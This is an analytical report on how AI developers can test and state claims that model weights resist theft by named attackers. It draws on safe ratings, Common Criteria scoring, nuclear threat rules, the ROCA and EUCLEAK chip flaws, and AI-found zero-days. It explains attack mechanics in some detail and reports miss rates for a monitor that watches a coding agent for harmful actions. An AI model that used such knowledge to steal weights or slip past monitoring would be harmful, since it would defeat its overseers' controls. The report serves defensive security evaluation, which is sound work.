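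| Machine granted to the testers | Effort needed to reach the weights |
|---|---|
| Computer at the reception desk | Not reached in 10 tester-weeks |
| Laptop in the sales department | Not reached in 10 tester-weeks |
| Laptop of a researcher who trains models | 6 tester-weeks |
| Server that installs software updates | 1 tester-week |

If the developer had tested only the sales laptop, it could truthfully have reported that testers who started inside the network failed to reach the weights. But an attacker who can choose where to start will choose the update server. Nobody has measured how hard it is to take over any of these machines, so the test supports a lower bound of only 1 tester-week for the network as a whole.

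Choosing the testers' starting machines at random does not help much. If one machine in twenty is as dangerous as the update server, three random choices have only a 14 percent chance of including one. Random choice suits an opportunistic criminal, who sends phishing emails to everybody and starts from whichever machine he gets, but a state can study the company for months and choose where to start.

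The people who will be judged on the result should therefore not make the choice. The testers could read the network's design and pick the machine they would most like to start from, or design reviewers could rank the machines by how few barriers separate them from the weights. If the testers fail from the worst starting point anyone can think of, the developer has a much stronger claim than if they fail from a random laptop. Because the ranking may be wrong, it is better to test several kinds of starting point, such as a researcher's laptop, an update server, a device in the server hall and a cooperating employee. The attacker may also hold two of these at once. Five starting points make ten pairs, so a developer can't test every combination, but it could test the pair that worries the reviewers most.

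Small details of how testers are given access can also change the result. Monitoring software may flag a login created last week for the test just because it has no history. An attacker who steals an engineer's login can hide among months of normal activity, so the testers should borrow a real one. On the other hand, testers who are placed directly on a machine leave none of the traces of a break-in, such as a crashed program or a strange email, so the defenders lose a chance to notice them.

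The developer can grant the testers too much. If one administrator can copy the weights without anyone's help, and no control would stop or detect it, giving the testers that administrator's login gives them the weights. The test is then pointless, but the developer has learned from planning it that it needs to take this power away from the administrator.

### Zero-days found by AI

Granting code execution was a substitute for a zero-day that testers could not afford. AI models may now be able to find them a real one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of a security firm as saying that within weeks the model had found critical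 flaws in every major operating system and browser, some of them decades old. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* puts the number of critical bugs in the thousands.

Sceptics replied that much of this was already possible. The security firm AISLE reported that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But as Nolan points out, AISLE's researchers already knew which code contained the bugs and gave the models that code. Anthropic appears to have had Mythos search whole programs.

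Suppose someone cuts a large program into 100,000 pieces, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model flags 90 percent of the flawed pieces and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones. When tested on only the ten flawed pieces, it flags nine and looks excellent. When tested on all 100,000, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, and somebody has to check each one. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak points in millions of lines of code and verifying that they lead to a real exploit, and that Anthropic claims Mythos did both by itself.

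But a second program could do the checking. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thinks smaller models may get comparable results if skilled people prompt them carefully and build better tools around them. If he's right, Mythos mainly reduces the skill an attacker needs. AISLE's experiment is good evidence that small models can recognise these flaws, but it does little to show they would have found them.

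Later evidence supports the sceptics' view that Mythos is not unique, but also confirms that the ability is real. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee in June that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had published its evaluation at the end of April, about three weeks after Anthropic published its report on Mythos. More than 100 security experts and executives then wrote to the US government, asking it to lift restrictions on the Mythos models. They said the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". Their request gave them a reason to play down the difference.

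TechRadar adds that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others had validated Mythos's abilities. Mozilla's account of working with Anthropic on Firefox, which Meserole cites, dates from March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement, so some of the outside confirmation may concern an earlier model.

Meserole argues that none of this was sudden. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found and fixed a flaw in the database software SQLite. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Forum has an interest in presenting these advances as unsurprising, but the earlier discoveries are still hard to dismiss. However, they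 were mostly in open-source software, which anyone can read. A developer's private software may be harder to search from outside, although a recruited engineer could hand over a copy.

### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. If that were literally true, a commercial model would have defeated some of the best-protected networks in the world.

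Nobody has confirmed Warner's account. The hearing was about AI and the economy, and the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from an industry association and three from research organisations. Rudd was not among them, so Warner was passing on a conversation. He was also arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

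The Associated Press, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), gives a milder version from an unnamed US official, who said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a testing exercise run by Anthropic and intelligence agencies. The official said this did not mean that the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

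Warner's words spread widely after The Economist quoted them. Its defence editor, Shashank Joshi, later wrote that taking them literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), Joshi also said a US official had told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team test of internal networks.

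If so, the red team may well have started inside. Classified networks are generally cut off from the internet, so an outsider would first need close access, an implant or a recruit. The testers would have been given that step. The result would then be some evidence of how well the networks contain an intruder, but very little evidence of whether a foreign service could get in from outside. This is an inference, since nobody has published the rules of the exercise. To judge the claim, readers would need to know where the testers started, which flaws they exploited, and whether the defenders noticed.

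The milder version still matters because a model that finds unknown flaws in well-guarded systems within hours could be very useful to a tester, even if people need weeks to turn those flaws into an attack.

### Tests that use or exclude fresh flaws

A government agency may keep its zero-days out of a friendly test because it wants to go on using them elsewhere. But zero-days kept secret can still leak. Nolan recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's, and that criminals and others later used the leaked code in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. When testers find a flaw with a commercial model, the agency doesn't have to give up a zero-day or keep the flaw secret. The testers can use the flaw against a copy of the developer's network and report it to the software's maker, who fixes it for everyone.

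The developer can test whether an attacker could get through the exit control, rather than assume it, by giving the testers a capable model, the control's source code and a month. The developer can then fix any usable flaw they find. If they find none, that is some evidence that attackers with the same model and similar skill wouldn't either, though it will become outdated quickly as models improve. It is little evidence about a state that has collected flaws for years, including some of a kind that models may be bad at finding, so the developer should still run the test in which it grants the testers a way through the control.

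Testers also need permission to use the model, and losing it at short notice can make a test plan built around that model unworkable. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to keep its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from foreign nationals, and it responded by switching them off for all customers. Some NSA analysts also lost access, according to Defense One.

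The same change weakens tests that exclude zero-days. If a model can find new flaws cheaply, RAND's 2024 scores for what lone professionals and criminal syndicates can do with zero-days are probably too low. A test without zero-days may then not establish a lower bound on the effort even an ordinary criminal would need to break in.

There is less evidence that criminals have reached this point. Meserole describes relatively unskilled criminals who profit from AI-written ransomware, which doesn't require a zero-day. He also warns that rivals can train models on a stronger model's answers and release the copies without safeguards. The security executive whom Nolan quotes said Mythos-like abilities would be broadly available in six to 18 months, and attributed that estimate to people at Anthropic. Counting from April 2026, that is between October 2026 and October 2027.

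Anderson's model of bug-hunting gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose AI makes everyone search 100 times as fast, a figure invented for illustration. The four testers with 1,600 hours could then expect to find 1.6 critical bugs instead of 0.016, and their chance of finding at least one would rise from under 2 percent to about 80 percent. Four criminals with the same hours and the same AI would also have about an 80 percent chance.

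The defenders search faster too. With the corrected arithmetic, Brian now finds 63 percent of all bugs in a year, up from about 1 percent. Paddy finds about 100 bugs in that year instead of one, and Brian has missed about 37 of them, so Paddy has far more secret bugs than he would have had without AI. After ten years Paddy has found about 1,000 bugs, but Brian has found nearly all of the million, and the chance that Paddy still has even one to himself is less than 5 percent. Without AI, Paddy would have had about nine secret bugs by then.

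That good outcome assumes programmers add no new bugs and every customer installs Brian's fixes at once. Neither is true, and even if both were, the early years would look bad for the defender. For now, a developer that worries only about criminals has good reason to give its testers a zero-day, or at least a model and permission to look for one.

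## How other fields claim resistance to a named attacker

When a developer gives its testers a login or an engineer's help, it changes which attacker the test imitates, so anyone who relies on the result needs a description of that attacker. Safe makers, chip makers and nuclear regulators have written such descriptions for decades. Their methods differ considerably, but in each field someone defines the attacker before the test, and the claim of resistance covers only that attacker.

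### A safe that resists tools for 30 minutes

UL, an American product-testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, rates safes under its standard UL 687. The current edition, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), applies to safes with combination locks. Testers attack a sample, and if they fail to get in, the model earns a class such as TL-30, a code that stands for a fairly complete description of an attack.

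| Part of the description | What it means for TL-30 |
|---|---|
| Tools (TL) | Hand tools, lock picks, portable electric tools, carbide drills, pressure devices, cutting wheels and power saws |
| Time (30) | 30 minutes of net working time |
| Area (no suffix) | The door and front face only |
| Attackers | Two people working together |
| What counts as entry | An open door, or a hole of six square inches through the door or front face |

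The tool list comes from the locksmith's guide *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*, the definition of entry from Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, and the number of testers from American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, net working time counts only the seconds when a tool is touching the safe. The clock stops while the testers change a drill bit or plan their next step, so a real burglary would take much longer than 30 minutes.

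A UL bulletin (2009) lists other classes that describe stronger attackers. TR means testers may also use torches, and TX adds explosives. The suffix X6 means they may attack all six sides. The toughest class on the list, TXTL-60X6, covers attacks with tools, torches and explosives on any side for an hour.

The TL-30 test doesn't include a torch or a saw cut through the back of the safe, so an attack tree would give both attacks a lower bound of zero. The maker doesn't need a separate scope statement to disclose these limits, because anyone who knows the rating code can see that it lacks TR, for torches, and X6, for all six sides.

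UL covers some of the untested attacks with construction rules. The body of a TL-30 safe must be at least as strong as one inch of steel, and the safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or have a way to be anchored. A rating in minutes is useful only if the owner's alarm brings someone in time. It would not help if burglars took the safe away and opened it elsewhere, which is presumably why UL has the weight rule.

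### Scoring attacks on certified products

Common Criteria is an international standard that governments use to certify the security of products such as smartcard chips. A laboratory analyses and attacks the product, and a government body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issues the certificate.

UL fixes the attack and observes whether the safe survives. Common Criteria evaluators instead look for any attack that works and score how hard it would be on five factors. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists them: elapsed time, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity, and equipment. Harder requirements score more points, and the total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) divides attack potential into five bands.

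| Total points | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

AVA_VAN is the part of the standard that covers vulnerability analysis. A certificate at the top level, AVA_VAN.5, carries a claim of resistance to attackers with High attack potential.

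Suppose that evaluators find a way to extract a secret key from a product. It takes a team with several kinds of expertise less than a week, using ordinary equipment on a unit that anyone can buy, but the team needs design information that only a few of the maker's employees hold. The point values for the first four factors are the ends of the ranges that GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, gives in a summary of the general tables.

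| Factor | In this example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 20 |

A score of 20 is in the High band, so the product can't pass at AVA_VAN.5 but could pass at AVA_VAN.4. If the attackers also needed access that was difficult to get, the score would rise by 10 points to 30, and the product could hold the highest certificate even though the attack takes less than a week.

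The secret design information accounted for 11 of the original 20 points. An intelligence service that has already recruited one of those few employees has that information, so its attack scores 9, which is Basic. Unlike the rules in the opening case, Common Criteria doesn't exclude recruitment. It adds points for the information a recruit could supply, and those points don't apply to an attacker who already has the right recruit. GlobalPlatform also notes that existing methods do not really consider multi-part attacks, the kind that states tend to run.

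A product can still be certified if it has a flaw that takes more than the claimed attack potential to exploit. Evaluators record such a flaw as a residual vulnerability. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs a certification scheme, requires evaluators to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next band up. At AVA_VAN.2, where the claim is resistance to Basic attackers, they report flaws that need Enhanced-Basic potential but not those that need Moderate or more because, according to FMV, evaluators working at that level typically wouldn't recognise the harder attacks. An empty list of residual vulnerabilities is therefore no evidence that the product resists strong attackers.

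Smartcard evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out. The distinction matters because one person may publish a script that others can run without understanding the flaw it exploits. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators add the two scores to get the final result. The total therefore measures the work required of the first attacker, whereas someone who later downloads the script only has to carry out the attack.

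GlobalPlatform's summary gives a smartcard attack at most 6 points for the time spent finding it, and any search longer than four months gets all 6. An attack that took two years to find therefore scores the same on this factor as one that took five months.

### Nuclear plants and enemy states

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attackers a nuclear plant must defend against, rather than leaving that choice to the plant's operator. Its regulations have contained these "design basis threats" since 1979. The NRC says they describe the attributes of adversaries who might attempt sabotage or theft of nuclear material, and that plants must defend against them "with high assurance". The public version, in section 73.1 of the regulations, includes trained and armed teams, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyber attack. The NRC withholds details such as the number of attackers.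 At least every three years, it also runs exercises at each plant in which a mock force attacks.

These adversaries include people the testers in the opening case could not imitate, such as a corrupt employee and a team at the fence. But section 50.13 of the NRC's rules, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, limits the operator's duty. An applicant for a reactor licence does not have to include design features or other measures specifically to protect against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person.

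The Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, adopted this rule in 1967 after an opponent of two reactors planned at Turkey Point in Florida argued that their owner should protect them against attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the following year. The exemption also appears in the newer section 53.110, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts* (last checked in May 2026).

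| Attacker | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|
| An adversary within the design basis threat | The operator, with high assurance |
| An enemy state | The government, through its armed forces and intelligence services |
| An adversary stronger than the design basis threat but not clearly an enemy of the state | Open to dispute |

The arrangement makes sense for a power company, which can't buy fighter aircraft. It also lets the operator make a strong claim about one set of attackers without implying that it could stop a foreign army. Under RAND's SL5, by contrast, the organisation holding the weights must withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

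The design basis threats in the bottom row have been challenged in court. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress ordered the NRC to revise them (United States Code, *Design basis threat rulemaking*, 2014). The NRC published its revision in March 2007, and two groups asked a court to review it (Public Citizen, *Petition for Review*, 2007). They objected that operators still did not have to defend against an attack from the air. The NRC replied that the military and the aviation authorities were responsible for active protection against aircraft. The court sided with the NRC in 2009.

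This kind of division works only if the government accepts its half and has the means to carry it out. Mock attacks on a plant don't test the government's half. The exemption makes the government responsible for stopping a foreign state, but a plant that has passed every exercise may still be easy for that state to sabotage.

### Measuring attackers' effort directly

UL measures resistance in minutes, but Common Criteria uses a point scale that evaluators agreed on, and the NRC has published no number for "high assurance." In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood and colleagues (1993) wanted a measure closer to those used in reliability engineering, such as the mean time before a pump fails. Time alone is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks will last for years, so they proposed measuring the mean effort an attacker needs to reach the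 next breach. Their paper was mostly a framework with a list of open questions.

Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden then ran experiments in which students attacked a real computer system and recorded the time they spent. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) divided the process into three phases. In the first, the students were still learning and had few successes. In the second, they used standard attacks and broke in much more often. In the third, attackers had exhausted the standard methods and had to invent new ones, so Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to become rare again. The effort between breaches in the second phase fitted an exponential distribution, as would be expected if breaches occurred at random at a constant rate.

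If that holds, we can read the tester-weeks in the attack tree more carefully. With a constant rate of λ breaches per tester-week, the chance of no breach in t tester-weeks is exp(−λt), so the rule of three applies with tester-weeks in place of trials. The testers failed to reach the weight store in 30 tester-weeks, which rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above 3/30, or one breach per ten tester-weeks. This supports a claim that the *mean* effort needed for a breach is at least 10 tester-weeks, a third of what the testers put in.

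An attacker can also get in with less than the mean effort. If the mean is 10 tester-weeks, the chance of getting in during the first tester-week is about 10 percent. The 30 in the tree is a fair record of what the testers did, but it is too high as a guarantee.

The constant rate applies only to the standard phase. A professional team that has tried everything it knows may be well into the phase of invention, where successes are too rare to measure in a test of a few weeks. An attacker with a stock of zero-days never has to enter that phase, because someone else has already developed the attacks. The attackers in Sweden were also students, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any particular rate.

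Schudel and Wood (2000) took up a similar idea for DARPA in *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance*. They proposed that the work an adversary has to do is "a quantifiable metric", a phrase Bellevue University quotes beside a discussion of safe ratings. They saw it as useful mainly for comparing the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems, which is easier than predicting when a system will be compromised. If the same red team needs 40 hours against one design and 200 against another, the second is probably stronger against attackers like that team, even if neither figure predicts how long a foreign intelligence service would take.

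*Cybersecurity Strategies The QuERIES Methodology* estimated the cost of an attack in money. In one example, an attacker trying to defeat the protection on intellectual property worth $30,000 had about a 25 percent chance of success, at a maximum expected cost of about $7,895. A quarter of $30,000 is $7,500, so an attacker who pursued the strategy to the end and wanted only money would roughly break even. This calculation leaves out attackers who stop early when success begins to look unlikely. An attacker who valued the property at $300,000 would find the same attack well worth the cost. The same cost, even if measured accurately, can therefore deter one attacker but not another.

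Designers can also write the attacker's effort into a requirement before they build anything. In a keynote talk, Sanders quoted one for a messaging system that had to keep all its critical functions while under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning. The system also had to stop 95 percent of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. This requirement resembles a safe rating but defines the attacker less precisely, because a carbide drill is a standard tool, while two firms could both call their red teams Class-A and differ widely in skill.

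### ROCA

A well-defined claim can still be false. In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners found a flaw in RSA keys generated by chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) report in *ROCA* that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL5+. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and reflect how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. The "plus" marks extra requirements, which for smartcard chips usually include AVA_VAN.5. The affected devices were also certified under FIPS 140-2, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. According to RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), Infineon's module for securing computers held the slightly lower EAL4+.

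An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the private key. To save time, Infineon's software picked primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a are the random parts. That left far fewer possible primes than a random choice would have. An attacker could guess the part that depends on a and use a known mathematical technique to find k. The pattern also shows up in N itself, so an attacker can tell at once which public keys are worth attacking.

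| Length of RSA key | Computing time on one processor core | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40–$80 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 years | $20,000–$40,000 |

The work is easy to split among processors, so a hundred would break a 1,024-bit key in about a day. That attack would score about 1 point in the general Common Criteria tables for somebody who only has to run existing software. In RAND's terms, an amateur could afford to break a 1,024-bit key and a criminal syndicate could afford to break a 2,048-bit one. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times larger.

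The attacker needs only the public key, which people share freely, and never has to touch the device. The researchers found the flaw by exporting a large number of keys from cards and studying their statistics, without taking the chip apart or analysing its code. An evaluation laboratory with the same cards could have done this too. The certificate was therefore wrong about an attacker much weaker than the one it covered, and it stayed wrong for about five years.

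The estimated time for the attack soon fell as well. The researchers announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 and held back the full method for two weeks. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) treated the episode as a case study in how quickly someone could develop an attack from a limited disclosure. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reported that an attack could take less time than first believed. Any bound based on the best known method can drop suddenly in this way, even if the product doesn't change.

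### EUCLEAK

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software, in its code for digital signatures. It affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to their accounts. To exploit it, an attacker needs physical access to the device. Certification at AVA_VAN.5 is meant to cover attackers with that access, so EUCLEAK challenges the certificates more directly than ROCA does.

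The chip signs a message by choosing a secret random number k, deriving a value r from it, and calculating

s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod n,

where h represents the message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key, d = (s × k − h) × r⁻¹ mod n. The chip therefore has to keep k secret while calculating its inverse, k⁻¹. Infineon's software did that through a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. The chip's electromagnetic emissions gave this timing away.

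Infineon had anticipated leaks of this kind, so its software multiplied k by a random mask before inverting it. An attacker would then learn only the masked number. But the mask was 32 bits long, and an ordinary computer can try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) lists remedies including a mask as long as the other numbers in the calculation and an inversion method that always takes the same time.

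The attacker must open the device and record the emissions for a few minutes with a probe and an oscilloscope. Recovering the key then takes between an hour and a day. The equipment costs about $11,000, according to Ars Technica in September 2024, and the attacker also needs considerable skill. *Yubikey cloning attack*, from heise online, reported that Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, called the risk low. That is reasonable for most owners, since few of them are likely to be targeted by someone who would take their key, cut it open and return it.

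Roche's timeline, which begins in 2022, shows that he noticed the timing leak and the short mask, then tried a generic attack that failed. He succeeded only after reverse-engineering the whole implementation. With a fixed deadline, he might have reported that the product had resisted his attack.

Roche counts about 80 certifications of the affected chip families over 14 years. The figures on his slides add up to 77 certification reports on 18 chips, plus 27 maintenance reports on existing certificates. If the 77 evaluations were independent chances to notice the same flaw, the rule of three would put each one's probability of noticing it below about 4 percent.

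But the 77 reports were not independent. An evaluator who renews a certificate usually builds on earlier work, and laboratories that certify the same type of chip share methods and ideas about where to look. Some evaluations may not have covered the signing software at all, because Infineon's cryptographic libraries are optional. The 77 reports might represent only a few real attempts, as when a firm tests an unchanged system ten times.

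According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products with BSI certificates had to be certified again because they met the criteria only with updated software. This makes it hard to defend the certificates' original claim in every case by arguing that an attack which took an expert two years to develop lies beyond even the top band.

The situation is less clear for other products. A BSI (2025) certificate for a family of Infineon chips lists four versions of an optional library, three of which Roche lists as affected and one as new. That alone doesn't prove that BSI still vouches for signatures made with the affected versions, since a certificate can cover a library for some uses and warn against others. A buyer would have to check the certificate's conditions as well as its level.

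### Why two broken products do not give a failure rate

ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a product claimed to resist a named attacker may still be vulnerable to that attacker. Both flaws went undetected for years in products that specialists had examined with more access and better equipment than most penetration testers get. Even a developer who claims resistance only to the tested attacker has to allow for the possibility that the test missed a flaw.

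The two cases are not enough to estimate how often certificates fail. An estimate also requires the number of products that researchers attacked without success, and people rarely publish failed attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 products hold certificates and researchers have publicly broken two. If independent researchers have looked closely at all 1,000, the failure rate is about 0.2 percent. If they have looked at only ten, the rate is 20 percent among those ten and unknown for the other 990.

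The researchers also choose their targets. Infineon's chips are in passports, bank cards and computers, so breaking one brings a researcher recognition. A small manufacturer with worse software may never attract a two-year project. Intelligence services and criminals have strong reasons to keep their discoveries secret, and the public list leaves those discoveries out.

Even the unit of counting is uncertain. EUCLEAK could count as one failure, because one piece of software was at fault, as 18 failing chips, or as 77 mistaken reports. Each gives a different failure rate, and the right one depends on the question. A buyer choosing between chips wants to know what share of them are weak, while a certification body worried about its methods would want to know how often its evaluators miss a flaw.

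A better estimate would need a random sample. A certification body could randomly select 50 certified products, give each to a new team with the means the certificate covers, and publish every result, including the failures. If the teams broke into five, at least 10 percent of the sample would be weaker than certified. The true share could be higher, because these teams would also miss some weaknesses.

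## How to state the result in a claim about model weights

The rating code on a safe shows the buyer what kind of attack the safe survived. AI developers have no such shared code, so each describes in its own words which attackers its security should stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several of these descriptions since 2025, and they raise most of the problems the developer in the opening case would face.

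### Anthropic's claims

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. (RAND's similarly named SL3 belongs to a separate scale.) Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution and had not established that the model needed them. Under the standard for weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

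The attackers covered are hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process the weights, and state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, "sophisticated" insiders, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

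Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A researcher with no espionage skills would count if his job let him request access, and he is also the person a recruiter would approach first. The definition is less clear in other cases, such as a technician at a cloud company who can physically access the servers but lacks permission to read the weights.

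Anthropic had widened this exclusion about a week before the release. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's policy history (2026). The version of 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it in a public changelog. But the new wording excluded an engineer with access to the weights who stole them for money, whom the standard had arguably covered before. This made the standard easier to meet without making such a theft any harder.

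Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) keeps these exclusions but gives a different reason for them. The 2025 policy left out states that target Anthropic because further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. In the report, Anthropic writes that defending against sophisticated insiders, and against state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic may therefore be unable to prevent these attackers from stealing the model.

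A second risk report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report's appendix on weight security excludes the same attackers. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises Anthropic as saying that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop them. Anthropic still thinks the industry should aim higher. Its 2026 policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for all developers and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

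### Claims without test results

In the May 2025 document, Anthropic says that penetration testers and red teams simulate attacks to check its safeguards and look for weaknesses. It does not say who they were, how long they worked or whether they got in. It also reports that outside auditors reviewed the design of its controls and suggested important improvements, and it disclaims "total assurance".

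The February 2026 report lists ten controls for the weights, including limits on the rate of outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access, and a block on software that Anthropic has not approved in advance. Anthropic explains each control's purpose but gives no test results. According to ai.rud.is' summary, the August report has a similar list of ten and also gives no test results.

Anthropic may have good results that it keeps confidential. But the February report is much more specific about a different safeguard, a program that watches for harmful actions by Anthropic's own coding agent. The program caught 91 percent of 187 artificial attacks, all 37 in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, 98 percent of 46 from another group of researchers, and all five that staff made by editing real records.

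Anthropic gives the sample sizes, so a reader can calculate how high the miss rates could be. By the calculation behind the rule of three, catching 37 attacks out of 37 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8 percent, and catching five out of five with a miss rate of up to 45 percent. Anthropic also says it has not measured how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misbehaving model. A reader can't do a similar calculation for the claim about the weights, because the report doesn't give the number of attacks or their outcome.

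The August report describes another test of the monitoring. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking it and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A claim about model weights could likewise start with who ran the test, how long they spent and what they found, including any bad news.

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of capability. Both address how much protection a model should have, so a company could follow either one faithfully and still have no evidence that a particular attacker had tried and failed to take its weights.

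### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Daily Sabah, which draws on Reuters, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, supported the rating on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that she told the newspaper the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published earlier in the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also put leading AI companies at roughly SL3. These judgements may not be independent, since people who study the same few companies tend to read the same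 documents and talk to the same staff.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If so, the reviewers could have rated Anthropic too low by missing controls it has never made public, or too high by missing mistakes in how it set up the controls it does describe.

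An outsider can still check part of the rating without attacking anything, by comparing two public documents. RAND's third grade of attacker, OC3, includes an insider with significant access, and a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" that grade. Anthropic's claim excludes insiders who can request access to the systems that process its weights, and the company says that defending against them is beyond what it has achieved. So Anthropic claims less protection against insiders than SL3 requires. Its actual protection may be better, since the rule requiring a second employee's approval is aimed at this sort of insider. But its own account fits a rating just below SL3.

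A design reviewer with internal access can go much further. He lists every person and program that can read the weights and asks what would stop each of them from making a copy. Suppose he finds that an engineer needs a colleague's approval to read the weights, but the nightly backup program needs no one's. Whoever controls the backup server can then copy the weights, including an attacker who bribes its administrator. The reviewer has found this serious weakness from a diagram and a list of permissions.

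He could be wrong if somebody has removed the backup program since the diagram was drawn. The more dangerous error is to find no gap in the design when the people who built the system made a mistake that only an attack would expose. A design review is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none exist.

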